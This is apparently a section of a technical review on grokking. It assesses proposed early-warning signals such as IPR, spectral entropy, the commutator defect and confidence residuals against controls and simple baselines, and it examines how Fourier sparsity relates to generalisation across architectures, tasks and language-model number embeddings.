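Some of the failed transformers may also have been slow to grok. Training stopped at step 25,000, when the three controls with a weight decay of 0.3 had test accuracies between 9 and 13%, far above chance. Either mirrored examples or the start of grokking could explain this. If these runs would have grokked later, their alarms were early rather than false. Longer training would show whether they grok.

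The last two explanations don't work for the networks trained on shuffled answers, which had no addition rule to learn. One possible cause in those networks is that Mehendale and Chopra's sum includes the constant term of each weight list, so the IPR rises when a neuron's weights acquire a common offset, even if they contain no wave. Repeating the calculation without the constant term would test this.

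### Oscillations in the early training loss

In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) looked for an early sign of grokking outside the Fourier spectrum. They tried to predict only whether a run would generalise. They had noticed that training loss tends to oscillate in networks that grok. Their measure removes the slow trend from the first 400 steps of the loss curve and takes the variance of what remains, so an oscillating curve scores higher than a smooth one. In one run, the network memorised half of the addition table in under 300 steps and generalised near step 7,000, so a reliable signal at step 400 would save most of the training time.

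Notsawo and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. They drew one heat map of the oscillation measure for each combination and another of accuracy on unseen examples after 10,000 steps. The maps look similar, and they conclude that the oscillations can indicate generalisation. The grid includes runs that didn't generalise, but they compared the maps by eye and gave no threshold, hit rate or false-alarm rate.

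The design also doesn't compare the oscillations with the learning rate and weight decay as predictors of generalisation, though both settings are known before training starts. Generalisation was most common when both were small, so the oscillations may add little to a prediction based on these settings alone. To test whether they add anything, one would have to compare runs with the same settings and different random seeds, such as Mehendale and Chopra's 30 transformers.

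### Spectral entropy

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, tried to forecast when grokking will come. They trained one-layer transformers on 20% of the table for p = 97 and measured the network's internal activity instead of its weights. Every 200 steps, they recorded the 128 values that the network passes to its output layer for each of 512 training examples. The variance of these values splits up by direction into shares p₁ to p₁₂₈, and the normalised spectral entropy is

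H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ / ln 128

This measure is the entropy used in the effective rank, rescaled and applied to activity. It is 1 when all directions vary equally and 0 when a single direction has all the variance. It fell from about 0.78 at the start to an average of 0.609 at the onset, which corresponds to a drop from about 44 effective directions to 19.

Truong and colleagues report that entropy falls below a threshold of 0.609 before generalisation in all ten runs, with a mean lead of 1,020 steps. Their definitions don't support this, because 0.609 is the mean entropy at the onset of grokking, so some runs must still be above it when they grok. In a repeat with five runs, three had entropies between 0.617 and 0.654 at the onset.

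The lead of 1,020 steps comes from a different rule, which triggers an alarm when the entropy has dropped by more than 0.05 over five measurements. The alarm came before the onset in all ten runs. Onset here means 99% test accuracy, so part of the lead probably falls in the period when accuracy was already rising. On another task, composing permutations of five objects, the rule gave an early alarm in only five of ten runs. Truong and colleagues attribute this to the short delay before grokking on that task.

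#### Forecasting the remaining time

For the forecast, Truong and colleagues fitted a curve to the remaining training time:

remaining steps = 245,000 × (H − 0.609)^1.65

At an entropy of 0.70, the forecast is that grokking will occur in about 4,700 steps. The 95% prediction interval is roughly ±6,000 steps, so the forecast is consistent with both grokking immediately and grokking 10,000 steps later.

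The paper also reports a mean error of about 4%, but this is for forecasts made one step before the onset, when a guess of "now" would be almost exactly right. It also claims that forecasts made about 12,000 steps ahead come within 20% of the true onset. This is less impressive than it sounds because many of the runs grok at similar times. The onsets in the five repeated runs were at steps 9,200, 11,300, 12,000, 12,300 and 26,500. A constant guess of 12,000, made without looking at the network, is within 20% of the true onset in three of them.

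Entropy carries some information about timing. The entropy gap explained about half of the variance in remaining time across all measurements, against 7% for the weight norm and none for a measure of training error. Truong and colleagues didn't test the simplest alternative, the number of steps already taken. For the five repeated runs, a straight-line fit to the step count would explain only about 12%, so entropy is probably a better predictor than the step count too.

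#### A fall in entropy without grokking

Truong and colleagues' own control experiment provides the strongest evidence against using entropy to predict grokking. They trained a two-layer network and a transformer on addition modulo 41, and both memorised their training examples within 500 steps. The transformer's entropy crossed the threshold, and the model grokked at about step 1,600. The two-layer network's entropy fell much further, from 0.76 to 0.15, but its test accuracy stayed near zero for all 80,000 steps.

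Truong and colleagues conclude that a fall in entropy is necessary but not sufficient for grokking. Using it to predict grokking would have given a false positive in this network, as the IPR did in the networks of Mehendale and Chopra. A little evidence suggests that the absence of a fall may be more informative. In a separate experiment, they disturbed the network's activity and controlled its weight norm. Two of 30 transformers failed to grok within 50,000 steps, and the entropy of both stayed above the threshold.

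### Curvature of the loss

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, measures whether the order of training updates matters. Xu updates the weights on two small batches of training examples, first A and then B, and repeats this from the same starting weights in the opposite order. The commutator defect is the distance between the two results, divided by the sizes of the two updates. It is 0 where the slope of the loss is constant nearby, and it grows where the loss surface curves. Computing it requires no test examples.

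Xu had earlier studied modular arithmetic, where the defect rose 600 to 1,600 steps before generalisation. The 2026 paper adds two tasks: translating commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and tracking how deeply brackets are nested. An alarm is triggered when the defect exceeds both 20 and 10 times its early value. On the command task, 12 of 13 runs grokked. In 11 of those 12, the alarm came 800 to 112,000 steps before grokking began, and in the other it was never triggered.

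Xu fitted these leads in the 11 runs with the formula lead = 0.149 × (onset step)^1.18 (R² = 0.99), and argues from the fit that warnings are proportionally earlier in slower runs. But a formula of this form would fit almost any early event. All the alarms came between steps 700 and 3,000, while the onsets ranged from step 1,700 to step 115,000, so the lead is mostly the onset time itself. A fixed alarm at step 1,000 in each of the same 11 runs gives an exponent of 1.21 and an R² of 0.985. It would also have come before the onset in the run that the defect missed.

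Xu's controls don't show whether the defect gives false alarms. Six runs without weight decay never grokked, and the paper counts this as no false positives. But a false alarm is an alarm in a run that never groks, so the controls would have to show that the defect stayed below its threshold in those six runs. There is reason to doubt that it did, because in modular arithmetic the defect grew 30- to 50-fold in runs that didn't grok, well above the rule's tenfold criterion.

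The defect may still be involved in causing grokking. On all three tasks, suppressing the part of the updates outside the network's main direction of movement delayed or prevented generalisation. This is evidence about mechanism, and a quantity can be necessary for grokking without being a good advance predictor of it.

### Changes in the network's confidence

Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, reported lead times and false-alarm rates for the same rules on held-out training runs. At each step, they recorded the log-probability that a transformer gave to the correct answer on each of 100 training examples, and summarised these values by 19 quantiles. Over short windows, they fitted a linear rule that predicts how the quantiles move from one step to the next. The prediction error, which they call the residual, is large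 when the network's confidence changes irregularly.

Their test set had five runs that grokked and 12 that didn't, so a run picked at random had a 29% chance of being one that grokked. They defined the onset of grokking as the point when test accuracy reached 99%. The last column of the table follows from their rates.

| Alarm when the residual exceeds | Grokking runs detected | False alarms | Median lead, in steps | Alarms that were right |
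|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times its baseline, once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 | 5 of 16 (31%) |
| 10 times its baseline, in two successive windows | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| 20 times its baseline, once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | – | 2 of 5 (40%) |

Wang and colleagues had fixed only the middle rule beforehand. Given an alarm under that rule, the chance of grokking rose from 29% to 40%. The 95% interval for the rule's median lead runs from 142 to 2,426 steps. On another set of random seeds, the rule detected none of the runs that grokked.

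These results look much weaker than the paper's summary figure, an AUROC of 0.93. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen grokking run scores higher than a randomly chosen failed run. It can be high even when a particular threshold works badly, because it measures only how the runs are ranked.

The weight norm ranked runs better than the residual did in a shared set of 22. The norm scored 0.98 and the change in norm scored 0.99, while the residual scored 0.41, slightly worse than chance. The residual's two scores come from different scoring methods, so they are not directly comparable. The norm probably did well because the runs had different amounts of weight decay, which affects both the norm and whether a run groks. The norm may therefore mostly reflect a setting that the experimenter already knew.

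For timing, however, the residual did better than the norm. When Wang and colleagues set each measure's threshold to give the same false-alarm rate on a separate set of runs, the residual detected 75% of the grokking runs, with a median lead of 274 steps, and the norm detected none. They recommend using the residual to judge whether the change has begun, and so which part of a run to study more closely.

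### Controls and simple competitors

The IPR alarm is unusual because it was tested on networks with no rule to learn. Most other signals have either a high false-alarm rate or no usable estimate of one. For several of them, a simple baseline performs as well or was left out of the comparison.

| Signal | Question | Runs that never generalised | Against a simple competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPR (Mehendale and Chopra) | Whether | 12, with an alarm in all 12 | In two-layer networks, works like a timer |
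| Gradient norm (Mehendale and Chopra) | Whether | 5, with 0, 3 or 5 alarms depending on the window | Not compared with a timer |
| Early loss oscillations (Notsawo and colleagues) | Whether | Included, but without a false-alarm rate | Not compared with learning rate and weight decay |
| Spectral entropy (Truong and colleagues) | When | A two-layer network, where entropy also fell | Beats weight norm and training error |
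| Commutator defect (Xu) | When | 6, without a count of alarms | A timer gives nearly the same lead formula |
| Residual (Wang and colleagues) | Whether, and whether it has begun | 12, with 6 alarms | Weight norm ranks runs better but gives no timely alarm |

### Forecasts that passed a blind test

Howe's paper has the strictest tests, and its results for grokking are mostly negative. Howe assembled 466 grokking runs on modular arithmetic and handwritten digit recognition. On the arithmetic runs, no forecasting rule worked with a false-alarm rate of 5% or less. Failed runs often showed more apparent progress than successful runs did before generalising. The same problem arose with the IPR in a much smaller collection of runs.

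On the digit task, a rule that combined several measures predicted generalisation a median of 10,400 steps ahead, with no false alarms on one important class of failed runs. It stopped working when Howe changed the training method so that the weight norm no longer tracked generalisation. A different probe, based on a spectrum and using no labels, at first seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. In a planned confirmation test, it gave false alarms on new failed runs, and Howe found that it had mostly detected the change in training method.

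The successful forecasts concern a different ability, in small language models. An induction head is a part of a transformer that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what followed it. It builds on a simpler part that attends to the previous word. In 30 models with identical settings, Howe set an alarm to trigger when the simpler part reached a fixed strength. The ability to copy typically appeared 975 steps later, roughly 15% of the training run. The models learned to copy in nearly the same order as their alarms triggered, with a rank correlation of 0.977. An alarm based on training loss had the same correlation but gave only 50 steps of warning.

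Howe turned the alarm into a forecast with an error margin. Howe used the errors in 15 runs to set an interval 300 steps wide that should contain 90% of future cases, and it contained all 15 of the remaining runs. Howe then recorded the rule publicly before training new models. The interval was right for all 10 wider models and for 9 of 10 models trained on a new artificial language. The forecast assumed a fixed gap between the alarm and the appearance of the ability, but halving the learning rate more than doubled that gap. Howe replaced the fixed gap with a rule that multiplies the alarm time by about 1.19, which was right in all five new runs.

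To test for false alarms, Howe set up 33 runs in which the copying ability could not form, and the final version of the alarm did not go off in any of them. The true false-alarm rate is therefore probably below 9%.

The simple alarm had failed one of these tests in a way that bears on the IPR. Howe designed a language in which attending to the previous word is useful in itself, and removed everything that would teach a model to copy. The alarm still went off in all ten runs, because the models learned to attend to the previous word for a reason unrelated to copying. Requiring a second signal at the same time, a slight improvement in copying, fixed this. The combined alarm had no false positives and a median lead of 1,900 steps.

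Periodic weights may be in the same position, since they can help a network fit its training examples whether or not it later generalises. If so, an alarm based on IPR would also need a second signal. Phase alignment is a candidate, because we can compute it from the weights alone and nothing in shuffled answers would make the phases align. It may not be enough for networks trained on correct answers, since the phases in Liu's run aligned thousands of steps before the network generalised.

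## Comparisons between trained models: when Fourier sparsity and generalisation come apart

The IPR could also be used to judge from a trained network's weights whether it has learned the rule, which is a less demanding task than forecasting grokking during training. This would work only if networks that generalise had similar scores whatever their training history, architecture and loss function, and networks that only memorise had lower scores.

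### Late and steady learners

Manning-Coe and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks on 70% of the table for p = 113, varying only the factor by which they multiplied the usual random starting weights. With a factor above about 0.4, the networks grokked, which here means that the delay before generalising was longer than the time they took to fit their training examples. With a smaller factor, they learned steadily. All the networks reached 100% test accuracy.

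The networks that grokked had a mean IPR of 0.43, compared with 0.53 for those that learned steadily, though both groups had the same data, architecture and weight decay. The networks that grokked were, if anything, slightly less periodic, so a high IPR in a finished network doesn't show that it grokked. The difference also depends on the training settings. With batches of 200 examples instead of 64, the two groups had about the same IPR.

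With batches of 64 and very small starting weights, Fourier sparsity and ordinary weight sparsity moved in opposite directions. Manning-Coe and colleagues set the smallest weights in each layer to zero and recorded how much of the layer they could remove before test accuracy fell. The networks that tolerated the most pruning had a higher Gini coefficient of the raw weights but a lower IPR. When they also raised weight decay tenfold, they could remove 95% of the weights for a 5% drop in accuracy, and the mean IPR was nearly ten times lower. They conclude that the Fourier representation was breaking down. With 30% more weight decay, the networks no longer learned at all.

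A neuron with only a few non-zero weights can't form a clean wave, because if only m of the p entries in its weight list are non-zero, no single frequency can hold more than 2m/p of the power. For example, a list with 5% of its 113 weights left has about six non-zero entries, so its strongest frequency holds at most 11% of the power.

But the low mean could also have a less interesting cause, since the mean IPR counts neurons with tiny weights as much as those with large ones. If weight decay had shrunk 95% of the neurons to tiny random weights and left the other 5% as pure waves, the mean would be about 0.04, although every neuron that matters is periodic. In either case, a mean IPR close to that of random weights doesn't prove that a network has failed to generalise.

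### The same task in different architectures

*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* compares the embeddings of three networks that had all grokked addition modulo 97. It measures the share of each embedding's total power in the five strongest frequencies. Two of the networks are feedforward and appear to use the paper's four-layer design, which has no attention.

| Network | Five strongest frequencies | Their share of the power | Delay before grokking, in steps |
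|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0, 16, 29, 32, 34 | 98.5% | 12,000 |
| Feedforward, GELU | 6, 12, 21, 37, 46 | 74.7% | 26,000 |
| Feedforward, ReLU | 6, 7, 11, 16, 21 | 75.6% | 80,000 |

Both feedforward networks would fall below a 90% threshold, which would seem reasonable to someone who had studied only transformers. They ended equally concentrated even though one took three times as long to grok, so this measure doesn't reflect the delay either.

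The transformer's 98.5% figure includes frequency 0, the constant term, which is an offset shared by all the numbers. If that offset held most of the power, the other four frequencies could make up much less than 98.5% of what remained.

The paper suggests that attention itself promotes sparsity, but its comparison can't establish this because it has only one run of each network and the training methods also differed. Going by the paper's settings, weight decay halved an unused weight about every 140 steps in the transformer but only about every 2,300 steps in the GELU network.

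Mehendale and Chopra kept the architecture fixed and varied the loss function and the activation. They trained five two-layer networks with each setup and recorded the final mean IPR, on a scale where a pure cosine has an IPR of 0.5.

| Loss and activation | Runs that grokked | Final mean IPR |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, GELU | 5 of 5 | 0.474 |
| Squared error, square | 5 of 5 | 0.457 |
| Squared error, ReLU | 5 of 5 | 0.332 |
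| Cross-entropy, square, learning rate 0.01 | 5 of 5 | 0.324 |
| Cross-entropy, square, learning rate 0.003 | 5 of 5 | 0.292 |
| Cross-entropy, square, learning rate 0.001 | 1 of 5 | 0.200 |

A cut-off at 0.4 would accept the networks in the top two rows and reject 15 others that had generalised just as well. Even the networks in the last row had an average test accuracy of 93.7%, just short of the 95% threshold for grokking.

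The ReLU value is close to 1/3, the score of an ideal square wave on this scale. The ReLU networks may therefore be as periodic as the others, with square waves like those in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*. But a mixture of clean and noisy cosines could have the same mean, so the mean alone isn't enough to show that the networks learned square waves.

Layer-wide measures differ even more. About four frequencies hold 90% of the power in the transformer's embedding, compared with about 34 in the first layer of the standard two-layer network, even at the end of training. The loss function is part of the reason. The target for squared error, a single 1 among zeros, has equal power at every frequency, so removing one frequency from an output that matches it changes the output by √(2/97), or about 14%. Cross-entropy can be low whenever the correct answer scores much higher than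 the rest, which takes only a few frequencies.

The two-layer networks trained with cross-entropy still needed 70 to 81 directions of their first layer to keep their outputs within 10%, or roughly 20 frequencies at four directions each. Mehendale and Chopra attribute the remaining gap to the architecture, because attention passes only a few directions on to the transformer's ReLU layer.

### Output, embedding and the choice of axes

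The part of the network one measures also matters. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) compared two places in the same transformers, which have 11,856 parameters and a 16-dimensional embedding, small enough to examine completely. Ootani trained 42 models on addition modulo 7 and 42 on addition modulo 10, with the sums written as text. Some generalised and others memorised, so Ootani could correlate Fourier concentration with accuracy on held-out sums.

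For the output, Ootani recorded the score of the correct answer for every pair (a, b), took a two-dimensional Fourier transform of this table, and measured how much a single frequency dominated. For the embedding, Ootani measured how concentrated each dimension was separately.

| Modulus | Reached 70% held-out accuracy | Output concentration and accuracy | Embedding concentration and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
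| 7 | 39 of 42 | r = 0.37 (95% interval 0.08 to 0.61) | Almost no correlation |
| 10 | 5 of 42 | r = 0.65 (95% interval 0.43 to 0.80) | Almost no correlation |

The output result is weaker than it looks. Only three models failed modulo 7 and five succeeded modulo 10, so a few models largely determine each correlation. Ootani also calls the link partly definitional, because a model that follows a periodic rule will tend to have periodic scores. Computing the measure also requires the correct answer to every sum, including the held-out ones, so anyone who can compute it can compute test accuracy.

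The measure also does not show how close a model is to Gromov's exact solution. In that solution, the correct answer has nearly the same score for every pair, so the table would be almost flat.

Ootani regards the missing correlation in the embedding as the more informative finding, and concludes that these models don't arrange their digits on the circles that Nanda and colleagues found. But such a pattern is hard to detect with such small moduli, because random lists of seven and ten weights already have average IPRs of 0.43 and 0.32 when each frequency is counted once.

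Ootani's other experiments suggest that comparisons based on one run per network can be unreliable. Changing the number of processor threads affects only the order in which the computer adds numbers, and therefore the rounding errors. In 49 of 300 pairs of otherwise identical runs, this changed whether the model generalised, although the overall success rate stayed about the same.

#### How a rotation hides frequencies

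A measure that treats each embedding dimension separately has a further problem, because the dimensions of a transformer's embedding have no fixed meaning. In a transformer like Mehendale and Chopra's, one can rotate all the embedding vectors and apply the matching rotation to every matrix that reads from or writes to the same space. This leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but each dimension now contains a mixture of the original ones.

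Suppose one dimension is a cosine of frequency 3 and another is a cosine of frequency 7, with equal amplitudes. Each has an IPR of 1. After a 45-degree rotation, each dimension contains both frequencies in equal parts and has an IPR of 0.5.

More generally, if an embedding uses m equally strong frequencies, each with a cosine and a sine component, the average IPR per dimension after a random rotation is 2/(m + 1). With four frequencies this is 0.4, ten times the value for random weights. With all 48 frequencies it is 0.041, about the same as for random weights, even though the embedding consists entirely of clean waves. The realistic maximum of a per-dimension IPR for a transformer may therefore be far below 1.

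A rotation doesn't change each frequency's total power over all dimensions, so computing the shares from these totals avoids the problem. The top-five shares in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* are computed this way. Hidden neurons don't need this correction, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, so rotating their activity before that step would change what the network computes.

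Comparisons between networks have the same problem. Mehendale and Chopra took the hidden activity of one two-layer network and fed it into the output layer of another that had started from different random weights. Accuracy was 1.0%, which is chance, but it rose to 95.8% after they used training examples to fit a rotation between the two networks' activity. The same procedure failed with activity from a network trained on shuffled answers, so fitting a rotation isn't enough on its own to produce the high accuracy.

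#### Generalising with a random embedding

A network can also generalise while its embedding stays completely unstructured. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta and co-workers froze the embedding at random values and trained only the rest of the transformer, so the embedding's spectrum could not change. The transformer still grokked on addition, subtraction and multiplication.

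Freezing a sparse embedding was sometimes worse than freezing a random one. A frozen embedding from a transformer that had grokked addition kept a new transformer from grokking multiplication, even when it trained on 90% of the multiplication table, so sparsity in the wrong Fourier basis evidently does not help.

### Multiplication and the order of the numbers

Multiplication needs different waves because its weights are periodic only when the numbers are ordered by exponent (discrete logarithm). Suppose p = 5 and a neuron's weights for the numbers 1, 2, 4, 3, in that order, are 1, −1, 1, −1, which is a single-frequency wave. In the ordinary order 0 to 4, with a weight of 0 for the number 0, the weights are (0, 1, −1, −1, 1). The two available frequencies now have equal power, so the IPR is 0.5, the lowest value possible without a constant term.

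The same happens for any prime p. A cosine wave in the logarithmic order and its matching sine wave together have exactly equal power at every ordinary frequency. A network that has learned multiplication better can therefore have an embedding with a flatter ordinary spectrum.

*Towards Empirical Interpretation* keeps the ordinary transform and uses two measures instead of one. For each frequency k, μₖ is the list of cosine coefficients across all embedding dimensions, and νₖ is the list of sine coefficients. K is the number of frequencies, which is 48 for p = 97.

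**Fourier Frequency Density (FFD)** is the fraction of coefficients that are large compared with the largest one:

FFD = (1/2K) · Σ ( [‖μₖ‖ > ½ max ‖μ‖] + [‖νₖ‖ > ½ max ‖ν‖] )

Each square bracket counts as 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. An embedding with four equally strong frequencies has an FFD of 8/96, or 0.08, and a random one has an FFD of about 1.

**Fourier Coefficient Ratio (FCR)** compares the cosine and sine parts of each frequency:

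FCR = (1/K) · Σ min( ‖μₖ‖/‖νₖ‖ , ‖νₖ‖/‖μₖ‖ )

It is 1 when the two parts are equally strong and near 0 when one is much stronger. Both measures use lengths taken over all dimensions, so rotating the embedding doesn't change them.

FFD suits addition and FCR suits multiplication, as the results for one-layer transformers with p = 97 show:

| Task | Generalises late | FFD of the embedding | FCR of the embedding |
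|---|---|---|---|
| a + b and a − b | Yes | Falls | Stays high |
| a · b | Yes | Stays at 1 | Falls |
| ab + b | Yes | Falls | Falls |
| a² + ab + b² | No | Unchanged | – |

An unchanged FFD is therefore ambiguous, because it occurs both in a network that has learned multiplication and in one that has failed on a² + ab + b².

FCR also has a weakness, because it reflects a symmetry in the weights rather than their sparsity. In the example for p = 5, the numbers 1 and 4 have the same weight, and so do 2 and 3. When the weights at a and p − a are equal, the list contains only cosines in the ordinary order. Waves with an even number of cycles in the logarithmic order have this symmetry. Those with an odd number have opposite weights at a and p − a, so they contain only sines in the ordinary order. FCR falls when a network uses more of the even waves than the odd ones, or the reverse. A network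 that had learned multiplication with equal power in even and odd waves would still have an FCR of 1.

The results for aⁿ + bⁿ fit this explanation because FCR fell further when n was even. Even powers of a and p − a are equal modulo p, so the network doesn't need to distinguish the two numbers.

### Fourier spikes in language models

Periodic number representations also appear in language models trained on ordinary text. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 and summed the power at each frequency across all dimensions. Transformers, recurrent networks and older word embeddings all had spikes at periods of 2, 5 and 10. So did a count of how often each number occurs in the training text. People write round numbers more often than nearby numbers, which probably explains these periods.

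To test whether the spikes were useful, Fu and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict n mod T from the embedding of n. For T = 10, n mod T is the last digit of n. They scored the probes so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. All the models in the table were trained on the same 10 billion tokens of text.

| System | Spikes at 2, 5 and 10 | Reading n mod 2 | Reading n mod 10 |
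|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Yes | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent network | Yes | 95 | 78 |
| word2vec, a word embedding | Yes | – | 29 |
| LSTM, an older recurrent network | Yes | Chance | Chance |
| Raw number counts | Yes | Chance | Chance |

Fu and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and changed the training text. They replaced every number with a random one, drawn so that each number kept its overall frequency. A transformer trained on this text had almost the same Fourier spikes as one trained on the original, but probes could read the remainders no better than chance. When they instead moved whole sequences of numbers into other passages, the probe score for the last digit fell from 85 to 29. The frequencies of the numbers are enough to produce the spikes, but readable remainders depend on the contexts in which the numbers appear.

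#### Why a spike is necessary but not sufficient

Fu and colleagues also proved a theorem about this gap. They group the numbers into T classes by their remainder when divided by T, and define Φ as the total power at period T and its harmonics. Φ divided by the number of embeddings equals the variance between the classes' average embeddings.

If Φ is zero, all the classes have the same average. Logistic regression, the kind of linear probe that Fu and colleagues used, then can't do better than chance, because its best fit gives the same prediction for every embedding. As worded, the theorem covers every linear probe, which is slightly too strong. For example, if the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 have the values −1, 0, 1 and 0, the even and odd numbers both average 0, but a probe that calls everything above 0.5 even and the rest odd is right for three of the four.

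For the other direction, they constructed a one-dimensional embedding

e(n) = A · (n mod T) + B · ⌊n/T⌋

where ⌊n/T⌋ is n/T rounded down. For T = 10, A multiplies the last digit and B multiplies the rest of the number. Φ depends only on A. If B is tiny, numbers with the same last digit lie close together and a probe can read the digit perfectly. If A = 1 and B = 10, the embedding is simply e(n) = n. A linear probe can cut this number line into at most ten stretches, and a long stretch contains every last digit equally often. For 1,000 numbers, its accuracy can't exceed 10.9%, when guessing gives 10%.

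This construction shows that power at a period isn't enough, but it doesn't show that a visible spike isn't enough, because the spectrum of e(n) = n slopes smoothly past period 10 without a peak. A noisy example does show this. Each of 1,000 numbers gets the value +1 if it is even and −1 if it is odd, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 10. The power at period 2 is about 11 times that of a typical other frequency, yet the best cut-off tells even from odd numbers with only 54% accuracy. The spike is computed from all 1,000 values together, while a probe has to classify each number from its own value.

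The LSTM is a real example of this. It had more power at period 10 than the transformer, but its representations of numbers with the same last digit also varied far more. Along the direction that best separates the last digits, its ratio of between-class to within-class variance was about 1/100 of the transformer's.

A spectrum can also have a tall spike but a low IPR. In the noisy example, period 2 holds only about 1% of the total power, so the IPR would be close to that of pure noise. A probe can still read the periodic part perfectly if that part has a few embedding dimensions to itself, however much unrelated power the other dimensions contain.

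The difference between having spikes and having readable remainders also affected later learning. Fu and colleagues trained two of their transformers further on adding six- and nine-digit numbers. The one pretrained on ordinary text learned markedly faster than the one pretrained on randomised numbers, although both began the addition training with nearly the same spikes.
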